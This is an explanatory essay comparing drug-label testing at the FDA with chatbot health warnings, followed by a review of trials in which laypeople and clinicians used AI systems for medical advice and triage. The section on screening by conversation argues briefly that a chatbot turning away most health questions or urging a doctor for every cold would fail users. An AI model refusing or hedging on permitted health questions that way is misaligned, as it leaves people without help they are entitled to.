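When a medicine moves from prescription to open sale, the label has to replace much of the advice a doctor or pharmacist gave. Engineers rank information below design changes for controlling risk, but a pill can't question its buyer, so its maker has few other options. Drug companies therefore test whether labels work. Chatbot makers also rely on written warnings, and the drug tests give a good idea of what such warnings can achieve.

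### Understanding, choosing and using

Companies usually run up to three kinds of study. In a label comprehension study, people read the proposed label and answer questions about it, typically about an imaginary person. They can look at the label throughout, so the study doesn't test memory. In a self-selection study, described in the FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013), people apply the label to their own health and decide whether the drug suits them. In an actual-use study, people decide whether to buy the drug, and buyers then use it at home without supervision and report what they do in diaries or follow-up surveys.

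People can understand a label's main points and still get some of its criteria wrong. Catlin and Brass (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, describe tests of a label for lovastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. More than 90% of participants understood what the drug treats, the dose and how often to take it, and about 90% understood the main safety warnings. In an actual-use study, 209 people believed they could start taking lovastatin immediately, but FDA reviewers found that only three of them were right about every criterion on the label.

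Misunderstanding alone probably can't explain the 1% figure. The criteria covered age, cholesterol level, risk factors, medical history, pregnancy and other medicines. If people had an independent 90% chance of applying each criterion correctly, 53% would get all six right. But buyers also needed to know their own cholesterol level and medical history, whereas participants in a comprehension study are given such facts about an imaginary patient.

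Meeting every criterion is a strict standard, and many small departures from a label do no harm. Results were much better for omeprazole, a heartburn drug. In its actual-use study, 19% of participants failed at least one of six selection criteria and 21% did not follow the recommended regimen, but only 5% took too many doses.

Results outside a study may be worse, because participants know they are being studied. Catlin and Brass cite a survey in which 42% of people said they read everything on the label when they first take a non-prescription medicine. People who do read a label may still misunderstand it. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2022), in *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information*, found that 375 Korean adults misunderstood 20% of the words on non-prescription labels, compared with 9% of prescription instructions.

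### The FDA tests its own naloxone label

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose, which can stop a person's breathing. Its makers told the FDA that the cost of consumer studies discouraged them from seeking non-prescription approval. So, for the first time, the agency wrote a model label itself, with pictures, and paid contractors to test it.

The FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* describes interviews in 2018 with 710 people, a third of whom had low literacy. They included 430 opioid users and their friends or relatives, 140 other adults and 140 teenagers aged 15 to 17. Participants read the naloxone label at their own pace, explained what they would do if a friend overdosed, and answered questions about imaginary cases.

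The FDA set a target for each message in advance and compared it with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, not the score itself. The table shows six of the eight main results.

| Message | Target for lower end | All participants (lower end) | Normal literacy | Low literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 95.8% (94.0%) | 97.9% | 91.6% |
| Give the first dose | 85% | 98.2% (96.9%) | 99.8% | 94.9% |
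| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% (87.9%) | 94.7% | 81.4% |
| All three of these steps | 85% | 81.1% (78.0%) | 87.9% | 67.5% |
| Repeat doses if needed | 85% | 93.8% (91.8%) | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 91.1% (88.8%) | 95.1% | 83.1% |

The label missed its target for calling 911, the message the FDA considered most important, by about 15 correct answers. Of the 69 people who got this wrong, 25 never mentioned calling and 44 would have waited to see what happened or called only in certain circumstances. The FDA still accepted the wording because the result was close, the scoring was strict, and some of the 69 mentioned 911 in later answers. This is reasonable for the average reader but less convincing for people with low literacy, nearly a third of whom did not describe all three opening steps correctly.

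*sNDA 208411 / S-006 Narcan (naloxone hydrochloride) nasal spray, 4 mg* (Green, 2023), a set of FDA slides for outside advisers, acknowledges that comprehension studies cannot predict behaviour. The slides also describe a test in which 71 people used a mock-up of the non-prescription Narcan spray in a simulated overdose. The instructions began on a side panel of the carton and continued on the back. Several participants turned to the back first and started at step 3, which could delay the dose or prevent the patient from getting one. One explained, "in the panic mode, I just read the back of the box".

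The test was also easier than a real emergency. Participants had unlimited time to study the product beforehand, and staff told them to use the instructions and talk through their actions. The maker responded by moving steps 1 and 2 to the back panel, but did not test the new carton before the advisers met in February 2023. FDA staff suggested printing all five steps together.

In 58 of 318 US cases reported from community use of the prescription spray, somebody used naloxone for the wrong purpose, for example by mistaking it for another nasal spray. People who report problems are not a random sample, so this does not mean that 18% of users make the mistake. But questions about how to treat an overdose would not reveal this error.

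The FDA approved non-prescription Narcan (naloxone) on 29 March 2023, according to its *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024). An imperfect label was easier to accept because naloxone's safety was well established, repeat doses are safe, and someone who overdoses can die if their friends have no naloxone.

### A questionnaire instead of a label

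Several attempts to sell statins such as lovastatin without a prescription failed in the United States, largely because of doubts that buyers could tell whether the drug was suitable for them. Researchers then built a web app to make that decision instead. Users enter their medical details, cholesterol values and blood pressure, and the app uses clinical guidelines to tell them whether they can use the drug, should not use it, or should ask a doctor.

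In the first study, 500 people used the program at home, and clinicians then assessed them without seeing their entries. The Cleveland Clinic's *Study Shows Use of Technology Can Help Ensure Safe and Effective Access* (2021) reports that the program and the clinicians agreed in 481 cases, or 96.2%. But in 458 of those cases they agreed that the drug was unsuitable, and a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the clinicians about 92% of the time. The clinicians disagreed with three of the program's 26 approvals. The program also wrongly rejected 14 people.

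The next trial, TACTiC, focused on people likely to be suitable. The Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use* reports that 12,624 people completed the program's assessment and 10,332 of them (82%) were told not to use the drug. The others could arrange a video visit with a clinician, who checked their eligibility against verified laboratory and blood pressure results. In total, 1,196 people took part. Those who qualified could buy rosuvastatin, a statin, for six months, and had to complete a shorter assessment before each reorder.

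The program and the clinicians initially agreed in 90.7% of cases and disagreed on about 111 people. Participants' LDL cholesterol, the type that statins target, fell by an average of 35.5%, and pill counts suggested that those who continued to qualify took 95% of their doses. Nobody had a serious adverse event related to the drug. Even if all 1,196 people took it, zero events is compatible with a true rate of up to one in 400.

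This result is far better than the lovastatin label's, although the two studies measured different things. Participants entered their cholesterol value instead of judging whether it was high, and the program combined the criteria for them. However, all participants had answered advertisements for a study about heart health, and only 4% had limited literacy. Clinicians did not assess the 10,332 people whom the program rejected, so the trial cannot show how many of them would have benefited. AstraZeneca, which sells a brand of rosuvastatin, funded the trial.

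### Adding a condition to the sale

Until recently, the FDA approved a drug for non-prescription sale only if its label gave buyers enough information to choose and use it correctly. A rule the agency issued in December 2024 lets a maker add a further condition, such as an online questionnaire that buyers must complete before they can get the drug. The rule took effect on 27 May 2025, according to Hayes (2025) in *Convergence*.

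The maker must provide evidence that the label alone is not enough and that the added condition ensures correct selection, correct use or both. Some companies objected that they would have to prove a failure before they could offer a solution. The FDA replied that every added condition restricts access, so it should not approve unnecessary ones. For the same reason, it rejected many commenters' request to require a pharmacist's involvement in every sale.

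The rule also requires makers to report a failure of these conditions to the FDA within 15 days of obtaining the basic facts. Failures include cases where a buyer gets the drug without completing the questionnaire, or completes it successfully but cannot get the drug. The prescription version can stay on the market, partly for people who cannot use the necessary technology. As of July 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug under the rule, so nobody knows how well such conditions work in ordinary sales.

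### What a chatbot's warnings can do

Chatbot makers use several kinds of warning. Their terms of service exclude certain uses and set a minimum age, introductory screens explain the product's limits, and a line near the text box often warns that the chatbot can make mistakes. The chatbot may also suggest during a conversation that the user see a doctor.

The case for warnings is stronger than the lovastatin result suggests. Warnings cost almost nothing and leave the decision to the user, who may have nobody else to ask. Catlin and Brass cite a study of a label that warned more clearly about liver damage from acetaminophen (paracetamol) and explained what to do after an overdose. The label improved what people said they would do. Non-prescription drugs have an excellent overall safety record even though many buyers skip part of the label.

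But that record depends on which drugs regulators allow to be sold without a prescription. The FDA looks for a wide enough margin of safety that the benefits of nonprescription sale outweigh the risks, so a buyer who ignores the label will often come to no harm. Nobody has screened the questions people ask a general chatbot for a similar margin of safety, so a warning that is adequate for a question about a cold may be inadequate for one about insulin.

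Terms of service are a weak control because they depend on people reading them and recognising that they apply. The man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide could have understood that OpenAI's terms exclude diagnosis and treatment and still gone ahead, without recognising that they applied to him, because he was asking about his diet.

An introductory screen is easier to notice, but the user may need the information months later. The designers of the naloxone label assumed that people might not look at it until an emergency, so they cut it down to what a buyer needs to know and the minimum directions for an overdose.

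A permanent warning that a chatbot can make mistakes is the same for right and wrong answers. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, a user who follows the warning has to check 20 answers, on average, to find one error. There is a 60% chance that the first ten answers are all correct, and by then many people will have stopped checking.

Reminders within a conversation can be specific and appear when they matter. A user can act on "Do not take this with your blood thinner," but "consult a professional" is little help to someone who is using the chatbot because they can't afford one. More reminders are not necessarily better. Catlin and Brass warn that highlighting one drug warning may draw attention away from the rest of the label, and a chatbot that recommends a doctor for every cold may similarly distract users from its other warnings.

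Minimum ages differ from other warnings because they are meant to exclude people. If the only check is that users state their own age, a 12-year-old who wants to use the chatbot can enter a false one.

Makers could test these warnings much as drug companies test labels. In a comprehension study, researchers would ask people whether "not medical advice" covers a question about replacing salt. In a self-selection study, people would bring their own questions and decide which ones needed a professional, and clinicians would judge them separately. In an actual-use study, researchers would randomly assign users to different warnings and record what the users did over the following weeks. If 42% of users never follow up with a professional, as in KFF's poll, a trial with about 365 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 32%.

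### Screening by conversation

A chatbot can also ask questions before it answers, as the statin program did. If someone asks what can replace chloride, it can ask what the replacement is for. It can explain a word the user doesn't know, ask again if a reply is unclear, and wait to suggest a dose until it has the person's weight. A printed label can't do any of this, so chatbot makers have less excuse than drug companies for relying on warnings alone.

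The statin results may not carry over to chatbots. The statin program dealt with one drug and followed published guidelines, so researchers could compare each decision with a clinician's. A language model that makes up its own questions may ask the right ones in one conversation and omit them in the next. For the most dangerous topics, such as insulin doses or stopping a prescribed drug, a maker could require a fixed set of questions and let the model choose only the wording. The maker could then test the screening against the standard in the FDA's rule, which requires evidence that a warning alone is not enough and that the questions improve people's decisions.

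Screening still depends on what people know about themselves. Nobody can report an undiagnosed kidney disease. Asking for a fact, such as when somebody last injected insulin, is better than asking for a judgement, such as whether their diabetes is under control, but some facts require a blood test. The questions also collect sensitive information, and people worried about privacy may answer falsely or give up.

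Strict screening can also leave people without help. The statin program turned away 82% of the people who completed its screening, which is acceptable for a preventive drug that they can still ask a doctor about. A chatbot that refused as many health questions would fail the people who have nowhere else to go. Many of the others could ask a different chatbot, or start again and change their answers, whereas the statin's supplier could at least withhold the pills.

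## What happens when members of the public ask a chatbot for medical advice?

A chatbot can know the right answer to a medical question and still be of little use to the person asking. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how far these two things come apart in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.)

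### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that might arise at home, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on which of five courses of action was best: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The scenarios included unimportant details about the person's life, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

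The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) without knowing which. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. For every scenario, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Their list of conditions counted as correct if at least one was also on the doctors' list.

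The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Participants using it named one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants using it chose the right one | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

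On their own, the models named a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used them chose the right action no more often than the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, just under half of the control group would have. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

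Newer models have replaced all three of these. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and by June 2026 the default model in free ChatGPT was GPT-5.5 Instant (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how good today's chatbots are at medicine. The trial still shows how a correct answer can fail to reach the user.

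### Where the information was lost

When participants chatted with the models, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. The average was about 69%, roughly 26 percentage points lower than the 95% rate when the models were given the whole scenario. Fewer than 35% of participants then named a relevant condition in their final answer, so at least 34 in every 100 had one appear on their screen but did not name one.

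Part of the second loss may come from the scoring, which required only one match and so favoured long lists, while participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But participants were also poor at choosing which of the chatbot's suggestions to keep. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

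To find out what went wrong earlier, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine did not. They had all just read a description of the symptoms in everyday language, so they probably had difficulty knowing what to pass on. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

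The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two of the 30 transcripts, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In another, it told a participant in the British study to call part of a US telephone number and then the Australian emergency line.

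Two users appeared to judge the model as they would a person. One explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". But some users steered the conversation away from a model's mistake, and one held back information to test the model's suggestions against it later.

Better communication between participants and GPT-4o would not have prevented every wrong decision, because the model chose the wrong course of action in 35% of cases even when it had the full scenario.

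### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark, but these scores did not predict how well people using the same model did on the same condition. In several cases a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

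An exam question gives the facts a doctor would have gathered, in good order, and a list of possible answers, so it doesn't test either of the steps at which the trial's participants lost information. A model can therefore improve its exam score without getting better at asking about symptoms a user left out or making its main recommendation stand out.

Simulated patients did not perform like the real participants, although they should be a better test because they at least hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the participant in 300 conversations, using instructions adapted from earlier research. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, well above the rates for real participants. They were also too consistent, with either all ten or none choosing the right action in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

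A maker could not have used this simulation to identify the dangerous scenarios, as it could have if the results had been too optimistic by the same amount in every scenario. When a scenario was 10 points easier for simulated participants, real participants found it only two to three points easier to choose the right action, with a wide margin of error. The difference would have been about 10 points if the simulation had predicted real behaviour well. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real results.

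One likely reason is that simulated users are too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that an AI customer-service agent succeeded with 63.6% of human customers but with up to 77.8% of simulated customers, who volunteered all the relevant details, stayed polite and put up with its errors. Only 1.0% of the messages from customers played by GPT-4o were short, compared with 15.3% of those from humans.

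Researchers have tried to make simulated patients more difficult. *VeriSim* (2026) adds memory lapses, low health literacy and social or cultural barriers to communication, which cut the accuracy of seven models by 15 to 25 percentage points. One model correctly diagnosed a 45-year-old woman's heart attack in six turns when she described it clearly, but misdiagnosed it after 14 turns when she did not. These harder tests are not necessarily more realistic, because a test designer could add enough confusion to bring the average score down to the level seen with real users and still be wrong about which scenarios cause trouble.

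Simulated patients also speak differently from real people. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared AI-generated patients with human actors in respiratory cases and found similar medical content, but the AI patients used more varied vocabulary and fewer fillers and hesitations. Results from simulated patients alone therefore call for caution. For example, the flowchart-based triage system described earlier followed its charts correctly 99.1% of the time, but that figure comes from 37,200 simulated cases (*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts*).

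### A test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York had tested its advice on how urgently people should seek care, using written cases rather than members of the public. They gave it 60 cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and asked it to choose one of four levels of urgency.

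*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that ChatGPT Health underestimated 33 of 64 emergencies (51.6%), advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It also recommended seeing a doctor for 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

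The 51.6% figure comes from only four written cases covering two conditions. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis for the other five. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such errors. It seems to have had trouble with illnesses that are dangerous because of how they may progress. In the asthma case, it noted an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then dismissed it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

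The test also found that ChatGPT Health sometimes failed to show its banner with details of a suicide crisis line, in a way users could not have predicted. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the test format accounts for much of the headline figure. In the original test, ChatGPT Health had to answer with a letter from A to D and could not ask clarifying questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues instead gave the basic versions of the same 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude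 Opus 4.6. The table shows how often these models underestimated the four emergencies.

| Message | Required answer | Emergencies underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | A letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | A letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

The answer format clearly matters, though not in the direction that critics of the original test might expect. An earlier experiment with a different asthma case had found the opposite effect, with Gemini 3.1 Pro recommending emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot misses emergencies in ordinary use. On the basic versions of the four cases, ChatGPT Health had underestimated the urgency of only one.

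The free-text result is less alarming than it looks, because every reply that counted as an underestimate had recommended seeing a doctor the same day. Sixty percent of the free-text replies also made more urgent care depend on something the patient should check or report. In a real conversation, the patient could answer and the advice could change. But such replies, like the one about chest tightness described earlier, leave a clinical judgement to the user, and Hua and colleagues cite a national assessment in which only 12% of US adults had proficient health literacy. Scoring the replies cannot show whether a frightened person with asthma would go to hospital after reading one.

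Another small comparison was more favourable to chatbots. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, Brown (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the NHS's online symptom checker on ten simulated cases. Both AI models identified all five emergencies, while the NHS checker missed one. With only five emergencies, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### When people asked about their own symptoms

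Several newer studies involve people asking about their own symptoms, and most of their results are encouraging. The largest took place in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. The basic version let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The questions either came from the standard list that medical students learn or were chosen by the model.

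The versions that asked questions were on average 28% more accurate than the basic one. Whether clinicians or the model chose the questions made no significant difference. The gain in accuracy fits the Oxford transcripts, in which users left out facts they did not know mattered. It also suggests a fairly simple remedy, because all five versions used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with different instructions. Breda and colleagues note that most consumer chatbots still let the user lead the conversation by default.

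The chatbot also did better than clinicians who read the same conversations. For 517 participants who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, its odds of including that diagnosis among five possibilities were 2.56 times the clinicians' odds. The comparison favours the chatbot somewhat, since the clinicians could not ask questions. Accuracy is known only for the 9% of participants who reported a diagnosis, and that group leaves out most people who treated themselves at home. When the researchers surveyed 1,509 people from a general US panel, accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 77.7% among Fitbit users.

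People seem to like a chatbot to ask them questions, even if they have to wait longer for an answer. In a randomised comparison, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with both an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and one trained to ask for context. They rated the second more helpful, more relevant and better tailored. Satisfaction is a weak measure of safety, though, because users may be just as pleased with a wrong answer.

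*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system called AMIE at a Boston clinic. One hundred patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised what it had understood so they could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. Its list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Patients reported high satisfaction, and their doctors said the conversations helped them prepare.

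A physician watched each conversation, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk, but never had to. With only 100 conversations, the true rate of necessary stops could still be as high as 3%. The patients also had safeguards that a person at home does not. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, the supervising physician corrected any errors after the chat, and every patient then saw a clinician. The study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies, and patients needed a computer. It is good evidence that AMIE can take a useful history within a clinic, but it does not show what would happen if people used AMIE instead of going to a clinic.

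### A tool that improved people's decisions

None of the Google studies measured whether users made better decisions. A German trial did, and one of its two tools helped. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 laypeople a description that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, looked at advice from one of the tools, and chose again.

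| Tool | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, a symptom checker that asks structured questions | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Ada's advice led about one in nine users to a correct decision they would not otherwise have made, while ChatGPT's made no difference. The researchers had entered each description themselves and showed participants the resulting screen, so ChatGPT's failure to help cannot be due to users leaving out symptoms. Either its advice was not good enough, or people did not take the right message from it. In separate interviews, some users criticised generic responses and found too much information overwhelming.

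The researchers had picked Ada as one of the best symptom checkers, so not every symptom checker would do as well. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that symptom checkers' accuracy on such decisions ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%. Language models scored between 57.8% and 76.0%, and laypeople without help between 47.3% and 62.4%. A typical language model could therefore help a typical layperson, provided that person takes in the advice. The German trial took place in March 2024, so its version of ChatGPT is also out of date.

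### Has the gap narrowed?

Nobody knows yet, because the studies with newer models measured different things.

| Study | AI system | Users' own symptoms? | Users wrote the messages? | Measured users' decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kopka and colleagues | ChatGPT and Ada in 2024 | No | No | Yes |
| Sayres and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Yes | No |
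| Breda and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | No |

The first half of the gap, between what users know and what they tell the chatbot, has probably narrowed for systems that interview their users. Access to medical records could narrow it further. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing them, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* A record can show a diabetes diagnosis that the user forgot to mention, but not that they skipped their insulin injection this morning.

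There is much less evidence about the second half, in which the user decides what to do with the chatbot's answer. The larger loss in the Oxford trial occurred here, and a model that asks excellent questions can still list five possible diagnoses and leave the user to choose. Southern reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant matches the company's most capable models on OpenAI's own health evaluations. That claim is about the quality of the answers, and the Oxford trial suggests that users may not benefit to the same degree.

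A Chinese trial may soon fill part of the gap. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registration of a completed trial with 6,360 adults, but it gives no results. Participants read one of 48 cases and made a first guess, then consulted either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again, which shows how much each tool changes people's minds. The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under six minutes in the chatbot group, but the cutoff in the search group was only three minutes. This difference could favour the chatbot by removing people who glance at its reply and close it, and a safety test needs to include those users.

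### Imagined illness

The most common criticism of the Oxford trial is that nobody in it was ill. Participants were paid £2.25 and faced no consequences if they chose badly. Somebody with real chest pain has a strong reason to describe it fully, and can answer questions that a written scenario may not cover, such as whether it hurts more when they breathe in. Critics therefore argue that real patients would leave out less information than the participants did.

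Real illness can also make communication worse, because people in pain may type less, and fear or confusion may affect what they notice. The Mount Sinai researchers considered written cases a lenient test because real consumers leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real patients can also answer follow-up questions, which a fixed case does not allow. Both points are plausible, so it is unclear whether the Oxford figures are too high or too low. Participants in the Fitbit study had real symptoms, and the chatbot was still much less accurate when it left them to decide what to mention, so evidently it is not only bored volunteers who leave things out.

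Starting with imagined illness made sense because researchers know the correct answer to a written scenario, can give every group the same scenario, and put nobody at risk if a chatbot wrongly advises lying down when the scenario describes a brain haemorrhage. Bean and colleagues suggest moving to more realistic conditions only once chatbots succeed in scenario-based trials. The Boston study shows one way to do this, with a physician watching.

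### Is doing no better than a web search a problem?

Bean and colleagues also published a short summary of the trial, in which they conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. This is right about naming conditions but goes too far on choosing care, where the trial found no significant difference. Choosing care is usually more important, because someone with a brain haemorrhage can get treatment by going to hospital without knowing what the condition is called.

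If people would otherwise have searched the web, a chatbot that leads to equally good decisions does no added harm, and it may save them time. This is a fair defence against the claim that chatbots made the public less safe, but it does not show that they improved access to medical expertise, which is the main reason for offering them to the public as a source of health advice. Many people in the control group used the NHS website, which is free and written for the public, so a chatbot might compare better in a country without anything like it.

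The trial was also too small to establish that a chatbot group and the control group performed equally well. With 600 responses in each group, the margin of error on the difference between them is about six percentage points in either direction. The trial's ten scenarios cover only a few of the ways advice can go wrong.

Evidence from actual care is limited. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that tools underestimated urgency in between 2% and 17.2% of assessments, and none of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI. Those tools were built for triage, though, unlike general chatbots. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that studies of whether people follow a chatbot's advice rely largely on what people say they intend to do. Researchers have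 rarely observed whether people went to hospital when a chatbot told them to, or what happened to those it told to stay at home.

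## Do professionals use the same AI more safely?

Laypeople in the Oxford trial often failed to benefit from a chatbot's correct answers. A company that offers an AI system only to professionals relies on them to do better, especially when the system is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption on doctors by giving them deliberately wrong advice. Court records and usage data from coding tools provide less controlled evidence about other kinds of work.

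### Doctors given wrong advice

A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the clearest figures broken down by experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, and for each one they saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

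| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they still got most of these mammograms wrong. The earlier worked example assumed that professionals catch 80% of a tool's errors and the public 20%, which makes the public four times as likely to miss one. If professionals catch only 45.5%, that ratio falls to about 1.5.

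The AI product was imaginary, and a real one that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long. It isn't clear which way this biases the result. Radiologists may become suspicious if they see an error in every third or fourth case, but may stop checking the AI's output if they see only one a month.

Training professionals in AI does not fully protect them from its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some suggestions with clinically significant errors that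 the researchers had inserted. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether such training helps.

Professionals can do worse with wrong AI advice than with none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct AI advice made correct decisions far more likely, while incorrect advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI. It also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check. Showing the AI's reasons does not reliably help, and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer.

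One possible remedy is to have professionals form their own opinion before they see the AI's. This prevents simple copying but risks reinforcing mistakes that the AI shares. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites a study of pathologists who estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's estimate matched a pathologist's mistaken one, the pathologist became more attached to the mistake. A hospital that treats agreement between doctor and AI as confirmation could therefore be most confident about some of its errors.

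Another remedy is to withhold the AI's prediction in some cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. It reduced the damage from automation bias overall, but the clinicians missed more of the conditions that were present. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

To compare professionals with the public directly, researchers would show both groups the same wrong answers and count how many people in each group accept them. Dratsch and colleagues recruited only radiologists, and *What's the Difference?*, which is about self-diagnosis, recruited only laypeople, so their results can't be compared directly. The differences between specialists and non-specialists suggest that laypeople would accept more errors than doctors do, but we can only guess how many more.

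### When the AI is the better diagnostician

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses a case by asking questions, ordering tests and revising its conclusions. It simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide together what to ask next (KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). The researchers tested it on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results.

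| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians were generalists working alone, and in practice they would refer many of the hardest cases to specialists. Even so, the gap is large enough that it is unclear what a generalist would add by checking the system's diagnoses.

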